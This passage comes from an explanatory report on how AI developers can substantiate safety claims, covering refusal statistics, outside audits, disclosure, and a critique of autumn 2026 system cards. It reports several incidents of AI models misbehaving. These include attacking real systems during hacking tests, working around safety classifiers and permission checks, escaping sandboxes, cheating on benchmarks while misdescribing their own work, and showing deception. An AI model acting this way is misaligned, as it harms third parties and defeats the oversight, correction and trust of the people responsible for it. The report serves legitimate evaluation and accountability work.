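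OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They can then count undesired replies to forecast how often they will occur, and compare the forecast with real traffic after release. The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

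*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that deployment simulation estimates trends more easily than rates and cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The old conversations it uses also can't include attacks that people invent later, and the users in them were replying to a different model.

The developer with the 99% claim could borrow from these methods with little extra work by sending each of its harmful requests once as a bare question and once inside a realistic conversation, then publishing both rates. If the rates differ, it should advertise the lower one or explain the gap. Similar rates would be reassuring, though the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

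A bad test result should still count as evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a UK government test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and in replications it frequently attacked even where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

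### When a true claim expires

A safety claim that was accurate at launch can become misleading without anyone editing it. The developer may update the model or loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless requests. Attackers also find new methods, so a jailbreak test result becomes less reliable over time even if the product stays the same. New uses can make earlier results less relevant too. For example, a refusal rate from English-language tests of a chat app becomes poor evidence when the developer starts selling the product to schools in Brazil.

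The FTC's order against Workado requires timely evidence but sets no expiry date. A developer could use the following routine, which goes beyond anything the law spells out:

1. Keep a register of published safety claims, with the model version, safeguards and test behind each one. An engineer who changes a filter can then see which claims depend on it.
2. Decide before publication what will trigger a retest. Sensible triggers are a new checkpoint, a change to the system prompt or filters, a new tool, a new language or group of customers, and a public jailbreak that works on the live product.
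3. Run the 200-request check every month even if nothing seems to have changed, using fresh requests, and repeat the full test at least twice a year.
4. When a trigger occurs, stop using the claim in new marketing until the retest is finished. If the change plainly can't affect the result, record why.
5. If the retest fails, correct or withdraw the claim everywhere the company controls, including sales documents, and tell customers who bought the product on the strength of it.

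Monthly checks will occasionally raise a false alarm. If each check has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22%. This is a reason to retest after an alarm before announcing that the model has become worse.

A correction should leave a record of what the company said before. Anthropic did this in a dated list of changes two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The list included some figures that had been labelled "Mythos" but should have been labelled "Fable". A company may also need to revise a judgment. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

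For the 99% claim, a correction might read:

> Corrected January 12: In October we said that our model refuses 99% of harmful requests. We added web search in December, and the model now refuses 96% on the same test. We have withdrawn the earlier figure.

### What evidence from real use can show

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviours emerged only after a 24-hour review, while Anthropic was monitoring its internal use. Real traffic also shows which harmful requests people make, so a developer can use it to improve the next test.

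A random sample of conversations is less useful for measuring a refusal rate, because most users ask for nothing harmful. If 1% of conversations contain a harmful request, a sample of 20,000 would include only about 200. Two failures among those would give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.6% for the failure rate, even with perfect grading. The developer could find more harmful requests by searching conversations that its filters flagged, but would miss requests the filters don't recognise, which may be the ones the model is most likely to answer.

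A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. Someone who gets a working scam script has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a model wrote it. Some business customers may not let the developer read their conversations, and the developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

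## Independent testing and what has to be disclosed

The reasonable basis rule requires only that a developer hold evidence for a safety claim, not that it have the evidence checked or publish it. A developer may have good evidence that nobody outside the company has checked. Another may publish all its test results without any expert reading them, and a government institute may check a developer's evidence without telling the public what it found.

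The FTC normally asks for evidence in private, so a school choosing a chatbot can't tell a developer that ran a careful test from one that ran none. Outside checks and publication help, though neither can replace the evidence itself. An outside checker has less to gain from a high score and may notice mistakes the developer missed. Publication lets the school judge whether the test resembles its own use, and lets other researchers look for errors.

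"Independently tested" is also a claim that needs support. A developer that puts the phrase next to its 99% refusal rate implies that outsiders measured that rate. If the testers instead spent three days looking for malware jailbreaks, the phrase is misleading, even if they did that work well.

### Who tests the models, and on what terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing of the most capable models. Most private testers can only send requests and read the answers, as customers do. They rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Some face strict limits on the number of requests, or find that the developer has updated the model partway through testing, making their earlier results useless. Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the test requests, so a tester may spoil a private test by using it.

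Charities and the developers themselves pay for most of this work. Testers work under confidential contracts, and developers can strongly influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Even a tester with a right to publish has a reason to play down bad results, because it will need the developer's permission to test the next model early.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and developers have sometimes let them see more, including a model's reasoning and internal documents. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees. But developers still choose whether to cooperate, and most institutes publish little about their tests, though the UK institute publishes more than most. Governments tend to focus on national security, so they are more likely to test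 whether a model helps with cyberattacks than to check how often it refuses to help with fraud.

A developer that cites outside testers should therefore publish the terms along with the result. It could write:

> Two outside testers attacked our chat app for ten days in October. We paid them a fixed fee and let them publish whatever they found. They did not see our internal test results.

### What a full audit adds

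Brundage and colleagues propose going further by having independent experts conduct audits, using confidential information to check a company's safety claims and practices. They describe four levels of assurance, or confidence in the auditor's conclusions. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor uses | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
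| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off, and company statements taken largely on trust | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
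| 3. High | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

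The team recommends level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Level 2 is the lowest level that would be likely to expose a developer that ran ten refusal tests and published only the best result. Auditors at that level also confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. But checking a single refusal rate doesn't require a million-dollar audit. An outsider could write 500 new requests, send them to the live product from an ordinary account and have people grade the answers. That would catch a badly inflated figure, though it wouldn't reveal whether the developer had hidden worse results.

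A full audit is more useful for a broad claim such as "safe enough to release", which depends on how the company makes decisions as well as on test scores. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead people about the company. For example, the main chat app may be well protected while a version for one customer has weaker safeguards.

The word "audited" can mislead readers too. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, but the auditor promises much less. A developer with a level 1 audit should say that the auditor relied largely on the company's own statements.

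Financial auditing also shows how payment can distort an audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position could lose a lot of income by upsetting its client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but acknowledge there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement. Their interest doesn't weaken the Enron example, but it is a reason to want other estimates of what audits would cost and achieve.

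#### The Illinois requirement

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

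Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer has to hire the auditor, so the ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, and the auditor still has an incentive to please its client.

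Skadden describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the act and has internal controls to ensure that it does, while Crowell & Moring describes it as an examination of the model's risks and the measures that reduce them. An auditor who checked only compliance could confirm that a developer had followed its testing procedure without evaluating whether the procedure was any good.

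Customers may not learn much from the audits about a model's ordinary refusal rate. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the Illinois act, like the California and New York laws, focuses on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

### What belongs in the file of evidence

For each safety claim, a developer should keep a file that an outside reviewer could follow without help from the people who ran the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers start with a "claim inventory", a list of every safety claim in a paper, with each claim's scope, the evidence needed to judge it and the remaining uncertainty. The same list would work for a system card. For the 99% claim, the file could contain the records below, many of them similar to those the FTC requires IntelliVision to keep.

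| What the file contains | What the developer can usually publish |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the claim, where it appears and what it covers | All of it |
| The model version, standing instructions, filters and settings | Everything except details that would help people evade the filters |
| All 1,000 requests, grouped by base request | The number of requests and base requests, their subjects, languages and sources, and a few examples |
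| Every answer and grade, with the grading rule | The rule and the number of answers in each category |
| Human checks of the grader | The sample size and the grader's error rates |
| The statistics and the results of every run | The error margin, the number of runs and any disappointing results |
| Jailbreak attempts, including those that worked | The attackers' skill, time and success rate |
| Outside reports, complaints and other evidence against the claim | A summary of each serious problem |
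| Contracts with outside testers | Who they were, what access they had, who paid and who controlled publication |

#### Turning the file into an argument

Test records alone don't show why they support a claim. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer can organise its file the same way.

Suppose the developer wants to say that its chat app refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. Its argument would have to establish that:

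1. the test requests represent the harmful requests readers will have in mind
2. the graders caught nearly all the failures
3. a model with a true refusal rate below 95% would be unlikely to score this well
4. the tested system is the one on sale
5. the developer knows of no result that contradicts the claim

For each point, the developer would set out its evidence, its assumptions and what would prove the point wrong. The statistics might be sound, but the argument would fail on the first point because 50 base requests can't represent every harmful subject and language. This gap is easy to miss in a spreadsheet with 990 passes. The developer would have to test more requests or name the subjects it covered.

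A tidy argument can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that has already chosen a launch date could easily make the same mistake. It should ask someone outside the project to look for the weakest step in its safety argument. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which a level 2 auditor would check most or all of the safety case.

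### Four approaches to reporting

STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, is the most detailed of the four. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each scored for full, half or no credit. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was designed and graded, how testers got the model to perform, the results, comparisons with people, and how the results were interpreted. One criterion is whether the developer said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered this before testing.

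Small details of method can change what a score appears to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, when the models had to choose one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, made them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have compared the two. Still, readers who know a test's format can ask whether a harder version would give a different result.

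STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could earn full marks by clearly describing a poor one. It also excludes red-teaming, so it needs additions before anyone applies it to jailbreak claims. Most of its criteria would still suit a refusal test, especially those on the number of test items, which safeguards were active, the grader's accuracy and the margin of error.

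Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" for open-weight models that fits refusal claims more closely. It has separate fields for how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role play, long conversations and jailbreaks. Developers also record the test's size, grader and date, and what they did not test. The card states that the results apply only to that release. But test scores are optional, and there is no field for a margin of error. A developer could enter "99%" and "1,000 requests" without mentioning the 50 base requests.

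The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, applies to models that pose "systemic risk". Developers who sign it accept that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, a requirement that stayed in the code despite earlier discussions about dropping it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer is exempt from this requirement if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki).

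Under the code, developers report their assessments to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so a regulator may see evidence that customers never see. STREAM and the safety card are meant for documents that anyone can read. The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues combines the two approaches by linking the strength of a claim to who can inspect the evidence.

### When publishing the evidence would cause harm

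Disclosure can make a model less safe, most obviously when a developer publishes a working jailbreak. Fixing the weakness first helps, but the same attack may work on a rival's model. Test requests about weapons and the model's answers to them may also contain dangerous information. Even a table of refusal rates by subject could show attackers which subjects to focus on.

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the requests may end up in the training data of later models. A developer that publishes its whole test may have to write a new one for its next model.

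These are good reasons to withhold attack texts and most test requests, but not the number of requests, the grading rule, the error margin or the terms on which outsiders tested the model. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 50 base requests. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but think this explains only part of what developers leave out.

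Developers can also publish part of a sensitive item. STREAM requires an example question and answer for each test, but allows developers to black out the dangerous parts. A redacted example might show that the model had to plan a laboratory procedure, not just recall a fact, without naming the pathogen. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can learn a lot about a private test from a single published question, while most of the test stays secret.

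Open-weight models are a harder case. Chae and colleagues' safety card has a space for the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards. Keeping that method secret offers less protection when the weights are open, because attackers can experiment on their own copies. But publishing it could do lasting damage, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Naming the general type of attack without giving the exact text would warn businesses that use the model and give attackers less help.

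#### Letting a few people see it

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way to check evidence that is too sensitive to publish. They designed it for research papers, but a developer could use the same three tiers for its system card:

- **Public:** Anyone can get the requests, grading rules, code and model version needed to repeat the test. The evidence can support a claim at full strength.
- **Controlled:** Independent reviewers see the sensitive material in private. The developer publishes a summary, its reasons for withholding the rest and a description of what the reviewers examined. The evidence can support a strong but qualified claim.
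- **Restricted:** Not even confidential reviewers can see the evidence. The developer may mention it as background, but may not use it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

They illustrate controlled review with a hypothetical test of 2,400 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reviewers find the claim adequately supported but publish three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with people on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, and the researchers had not allowed for this in their result. The test did not cover a model working as an agent, and nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Readers learn a lot about the quality of the evidence without seeing any of the requests. They estimate that such a review would take a panel of five to seven people 40 to 60 hours in total.

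Confidential review still requires trust. Relatively few people are qualified to do it, and many have ties to the companies they would be reviewing. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the developer's researchers in the previous five years, and would log every access to the material to discourage leaks. Even so, seven reviewers may miss an error that one of a thousand outside readers would have found.

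A developer might also call evidence dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, so the reviewers should judge whether withholding it is justified, as well as judging the evidence itself. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk document, which allowed it to comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

#### When nobody outside can see it

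Sometimes even confidential review may be impossible, for example if a test uses classified information about weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues would then require the developer to make a narrower claim. The developer could object, correctly, that secrecy doesn't make its evidence any weaker. The FTC could still demand the evidence and find it excellent.

But readers have to decide how far to rely on the claim without seeing that evidence. A narrower statement gives them less false comfort if the developer is wrong:

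> We tested whether our model could help someone make a biological weapon, and we decided to release it. Nobody outside our company has reviewed those tests, so our decision does not show that the model is safe.

A developer should almost never need to withhold the requests in a fraud or harassment refusal test from outside reviewers, who can read them without much risk. If it still refuses to show them to anyone, its reasons are probably commercial. It can keep the requests secret, but it should then describe any refusal rate it reports, such as 99%, as a result from its own tests that no outsider has checked.

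## Where current system cards meet the standard and where they fall short

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for new models two days apart. Both also summarised their safety results for people who would not read a whole card, Anthropic in an executive summary at the front of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI in a separate safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Journalists and customers are more likely to repeat these summaries than the details in the full card, so the summaries need to make sense on their own.

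### Three statements and ten questions

The table shows whether three of the statements include the details a reader needs to judge them. "Not given" means only that the detail is missing from the statement. The developer may have done the work, and may have reported it in the full card.

| Question | Anthropic on harmful requests | Anthropic on jailbreaks | OpenAI on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
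| Wording | Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models" | No evidence found of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacker | Not given | Not given | Human red-teamers, for some requests |
| Attempts | Not given | Not given | Not given |
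| Source and number of requests | Anthropic's standard tests; no number | Not given | Real use and red-teaming; no number |
| Grader and its error | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error margin | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| System tested | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra; settings not given |
| Outside testing | Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself | The card has a section on external tests | Not given |
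| Contradicting results | The statement is itself unfavourable | Not given | Not given |
| Date | September 1 | September 1 | September 3 |

When a developer doesn't report a check, outsiders can rarely tell whether it kept the result private or never ran the check. Anthropic's summary, for example, doesn't mention how often the grader of harmful requests was wrong. Anthropic could still meet the reasonable basis rule if it measured this and kept the result in its files, but the evidence is weaker if it never did. A developer can remove the doubt with a statement such as "we did not check the grader's decisions".

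The most serious omission is the size of the differences. A rise in undesirable answers from 0.5% to 0.7% would fit Anthropic's phrase "somewhat more often", and so might a rise from 2% to 4%. The card has a section of results for single harmful requests, so Anthropic could presumably have included the two rates, the number of requests and an error margin in the summary. Numbers alone would not be enough. The developer that claims a 99% refusal rate is more precise than either company, but its figure depends on only 50 base requests.

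"Significantly safer" is ambiguous in another way. Researchers call a difference significant when chance is unlikely to explain it, but most other people take the word to mean large. With enough test requests, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant. OpenAI names the sources of its requests, which is useful. But if this comparison uses OpenAI's main safety tests, which were built around its existing models' failures, GPT-5.6 Sol started at a disadvantage.

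Anthropic's statement about jailbreaks covers only the most severe class, so it leaves open whether testers found lesser ones. A customer also can't judge the result of the search without knowing who searched and for how long. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak is some independent support, although its team used only fixed attacks and tested an earlier model, Fable 5.

### Attack rates and the number of attempts

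OpenAI's full card has a much better example of an attack figure, Gray Swan's 8.5% estimate for 15 prompt injections. Customers can see who made the estimate, how many tries the attacker had and how the previous model did.

A figure from Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is ambiguous when some of that information is missing. The agency Digital Applied (2026) summarised the card's result for prompt injection in coding as an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. That could mean that 0.41% of attempts succeeded, or that at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios.

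If Fable 5's 0.41% is the rate per attempt, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, compared with nearly 99% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still be safer, but its advantage would shrink from fivefold to less than twofold. Anthropic may well define the rate in the card, but a company that wants others to quote its figures accurately should include the definition in the same sentence as the number.

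System cards should also report totals alongside very small rates. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, but 0.01% of 10 million outputs would be 1,000 cases. The rate also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

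### Which version the results describe

Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, and it explains how it chooses which one to test. It uses Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to match what the general public gets. It also states which one it used for each result. Other developers with several products should do the same.

The card's two descriptions of Mythos 5.1 don't match, though. Anthropic describes it in the executive summary as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards", but writes in the introduction that it "has no safeguards". Perhaps the company tests Mythos with every filter off and sells it with some of them on. If so, the result for harmful requests would not exactly describe either product, and a hospital or bank would have to guess how much the filters change that result.

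The company's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, leaves customers with a similar problem. Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 was the most likely to help with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which can serve defenders or attackers. It also refused malicious requests least often.

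Customers can't tell from the low refusal rate how often the product on sale would carry out a malicious request. Anthropic could show them by running the same test with the production safeguards on and publishing both rates.

### Unfavourable results and corrections

Both companies report results that make their products look worse, and Anthropic puts some of them in its executive summaries. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, and attributes the drop mainly to requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A police force or a newspaper would learn more from this breakdown than from an average across all subjects.

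Anthropic is also cautious in interpreting some results. It notes that Opus 5.5's lower score on election integrity was within the margin of error. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in a worrying range on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people. This caution is reasonable, but it should apply equally to good results from saturated tests.

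Six days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. Those tests are better evidence of how the model behaves in new situations, because OpenAI could not have trained the model to pass them. Customers can see from the dated change log that the explanation has changed since launch.

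Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the most thorough search for contradicting evidence, which the company ran after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. After its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

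Finding all four known incidents was a useful check on the method, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic says its first scan was quicker and less complete partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. That was sensible, provided the first announcement made clear that the count might rise.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5. In 9 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards that protect products such as Fable 5 were off.

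The rate was 21% (9 of 43), with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. It applies to that exercise, not to ordinary use, but it is still strong evidence against a broad claim that the underlying model stays within its instructions. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside an independent report on the incident, so readers could compare the two.

### "The most aligned model in the world"

The boldest claim about GPT-6 Astra varies by source. In the Filipino edition of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model the smartest and most aligned in the world. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as its own most intelligent and aligned system to date.

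To support the claim that The Next Web reported, OpenAI needs to compare Astra with its earlier models. The Filipino wording also covers Claude, Gemini and every other competitor, so supporting it would require running the same alignment tests on rivals' current models. Even then, experts might not agree that the tests measured alignment. The post opens with scores of 98% on a mathematics test and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, but these measure ability. A company also has to support its claims in every language it uses, including any claims that a translator accidentally strengthened.

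Anthropic made a more careful comparison when it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for prompt injection. It named the benchmark and compared the model only with its own models, so someone with the scores and their error margins could check the claim in a few minutes.

Some launch statements claim that a release is acceptable without making any comparison. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and that these allow it to offer the model to everyone. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that skilled attackers have tried to get past the safeguards and mostly failed. To substantiate the claim, the company therefore needs results from recent attacks on the version it released, and reasons to think the remaining risk is acceptable.

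### Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It also reported fewer escapes from a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Kovacs (2026) mentioned the improvement in the headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

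In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The improvement over Mythos 5 is so large that 50 independent scenarios for each model would be enough to rule out chance. The lead over Opus 5.5 is only 0.2 percentage points, and Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small. Anthropic can therefore justify claiming fewer sandbox escapes than Mythos 5, but not fewer than any other Claude model.

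The test does not show that the overall risk is low. A model that leaves a weakened sandbox 3.1% of the time might do so more or less often elsewhere, and the harm would depend on what it did next. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The effect sizes that cheema found missing from the card would help here.

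In an outside experiment, peralice tested two models on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first peralice thought the graders had wrongly marked honest runs as cheating, because Fable's explanations sounded convincing. A closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The work is too tentative to be conclusive, but it shows why testers shouldn't rely on a model's account of its own conduct.

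#### The argument behind the rating

Anthropic bases its rating on a long argument as well as test scores. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) into eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment across many situations, if it existed unnoticed, would be "somewhat likely" to be stopped before it caused a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

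This is close to a safety case and much more useful than the word "low" alone, because a critic can challenge one claim at a time. The imprecise wording limits such criticism, because one expert may take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, and they could accept the same sentence while disagreeing about the risk. Anthropic published the report in redacted form and included Claude's review of it, which may catch errors but is not an independent check.

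The August report also came before Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic updated the argument in the new model's card. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but thinks Anthropic decides largely by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. His best example is from biology, where graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce certain research plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what number would have changed that conclusion. Unless a developer specifies that number before the test, outsiders can't tell whether the result affected its decision.

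In outside testing, METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, using the API and some information from Anthropic. It worked with an early snapshot of the model and recorded its observations on September 23, more than six weeks before the launch. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The summary sets a good example by stating these terms at the top. But the test does not show how often Mythos 5.2 refuses harmful requests or escapes a sandbox, so a launch post that mentioned "independent testing by METR" next to either rate would mislead customers.

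### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

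Dropping a planned release costs money, so OpenAI's decision to do so is evidence that its standards can affect what it sells, but not that they are high enough. Saying that a model fell short doesn't tell customers which tests it failed or what score it needed, and they would need both to apply the standard themselves.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Many customers will infer that the new model passed where GPT-6.1 failed, so the release implies a safety claim even if OpenAI never states it. For outsiders to check that inference, OpenAI would have to publish the pass marks and both models' scores, though it could still keep the test requests private.

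### What outside reviews of the documents have found

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score was 40 out of 100, and that a weighted average for leading developers fell 9 points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosure of information about the model itself.

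The index shows that companies can publish system cards, as these do, without being open about the basics. A low score doesn't show that a company's safety claims are false, because the company may have good evidence it hasn't published. The index is also older than the system cards of autumn 2026.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also list what is typically missing for different kinds of claim. When developers report a refusal rate, they tend not to publish the requests, the instructions to graders or their reasons for considering the score good enough. When they report that red-teamers saw no dangerous increase in ability, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the most cooperative disclosure available for study to be the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a public technical report, a risk assessment and outside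 evaluations. Even there, key parts of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not repeat the safety tests.

The danger of publishing test requests and attack methods can explain some of these omissions, but not a missing sample size or error margin. The more likely reason is that a summary reads better without those figures, but including them would add only a line or two.

#### Turning the claims in system cards into tests

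Testing a card's claims is a more direct way to judge it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) collected 56 safety claims about mental health and self-harm, violence, and bias from the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Outsiders could test only 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the models. Most of the others were about internal behaviour or evaluations that nobody outside the company could repeat. The researchers then searched SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, for prompts that would test the 29 claims, and found suitable ones for 17. A developer could therefore score perfectly on SORRY-Bench without providing any evidence for the other 12, even though the benchmark and the claims covered the same broad subjects.

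Refusals were a suitable measure for only 9 of the 17 documented claims. One of the other claims was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, and a harmful answer would confirm it.

The main experiment started with 97 harmful requests, and both models refused more than 95% of them. The team then used seven methods of changing the text to produce 1,836 altered versions, and looked for cases where a model refused the original but answered the altered version. Automated graders flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6%). In the rest, the new wording had lost the harmful intent or the model had not really complied. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

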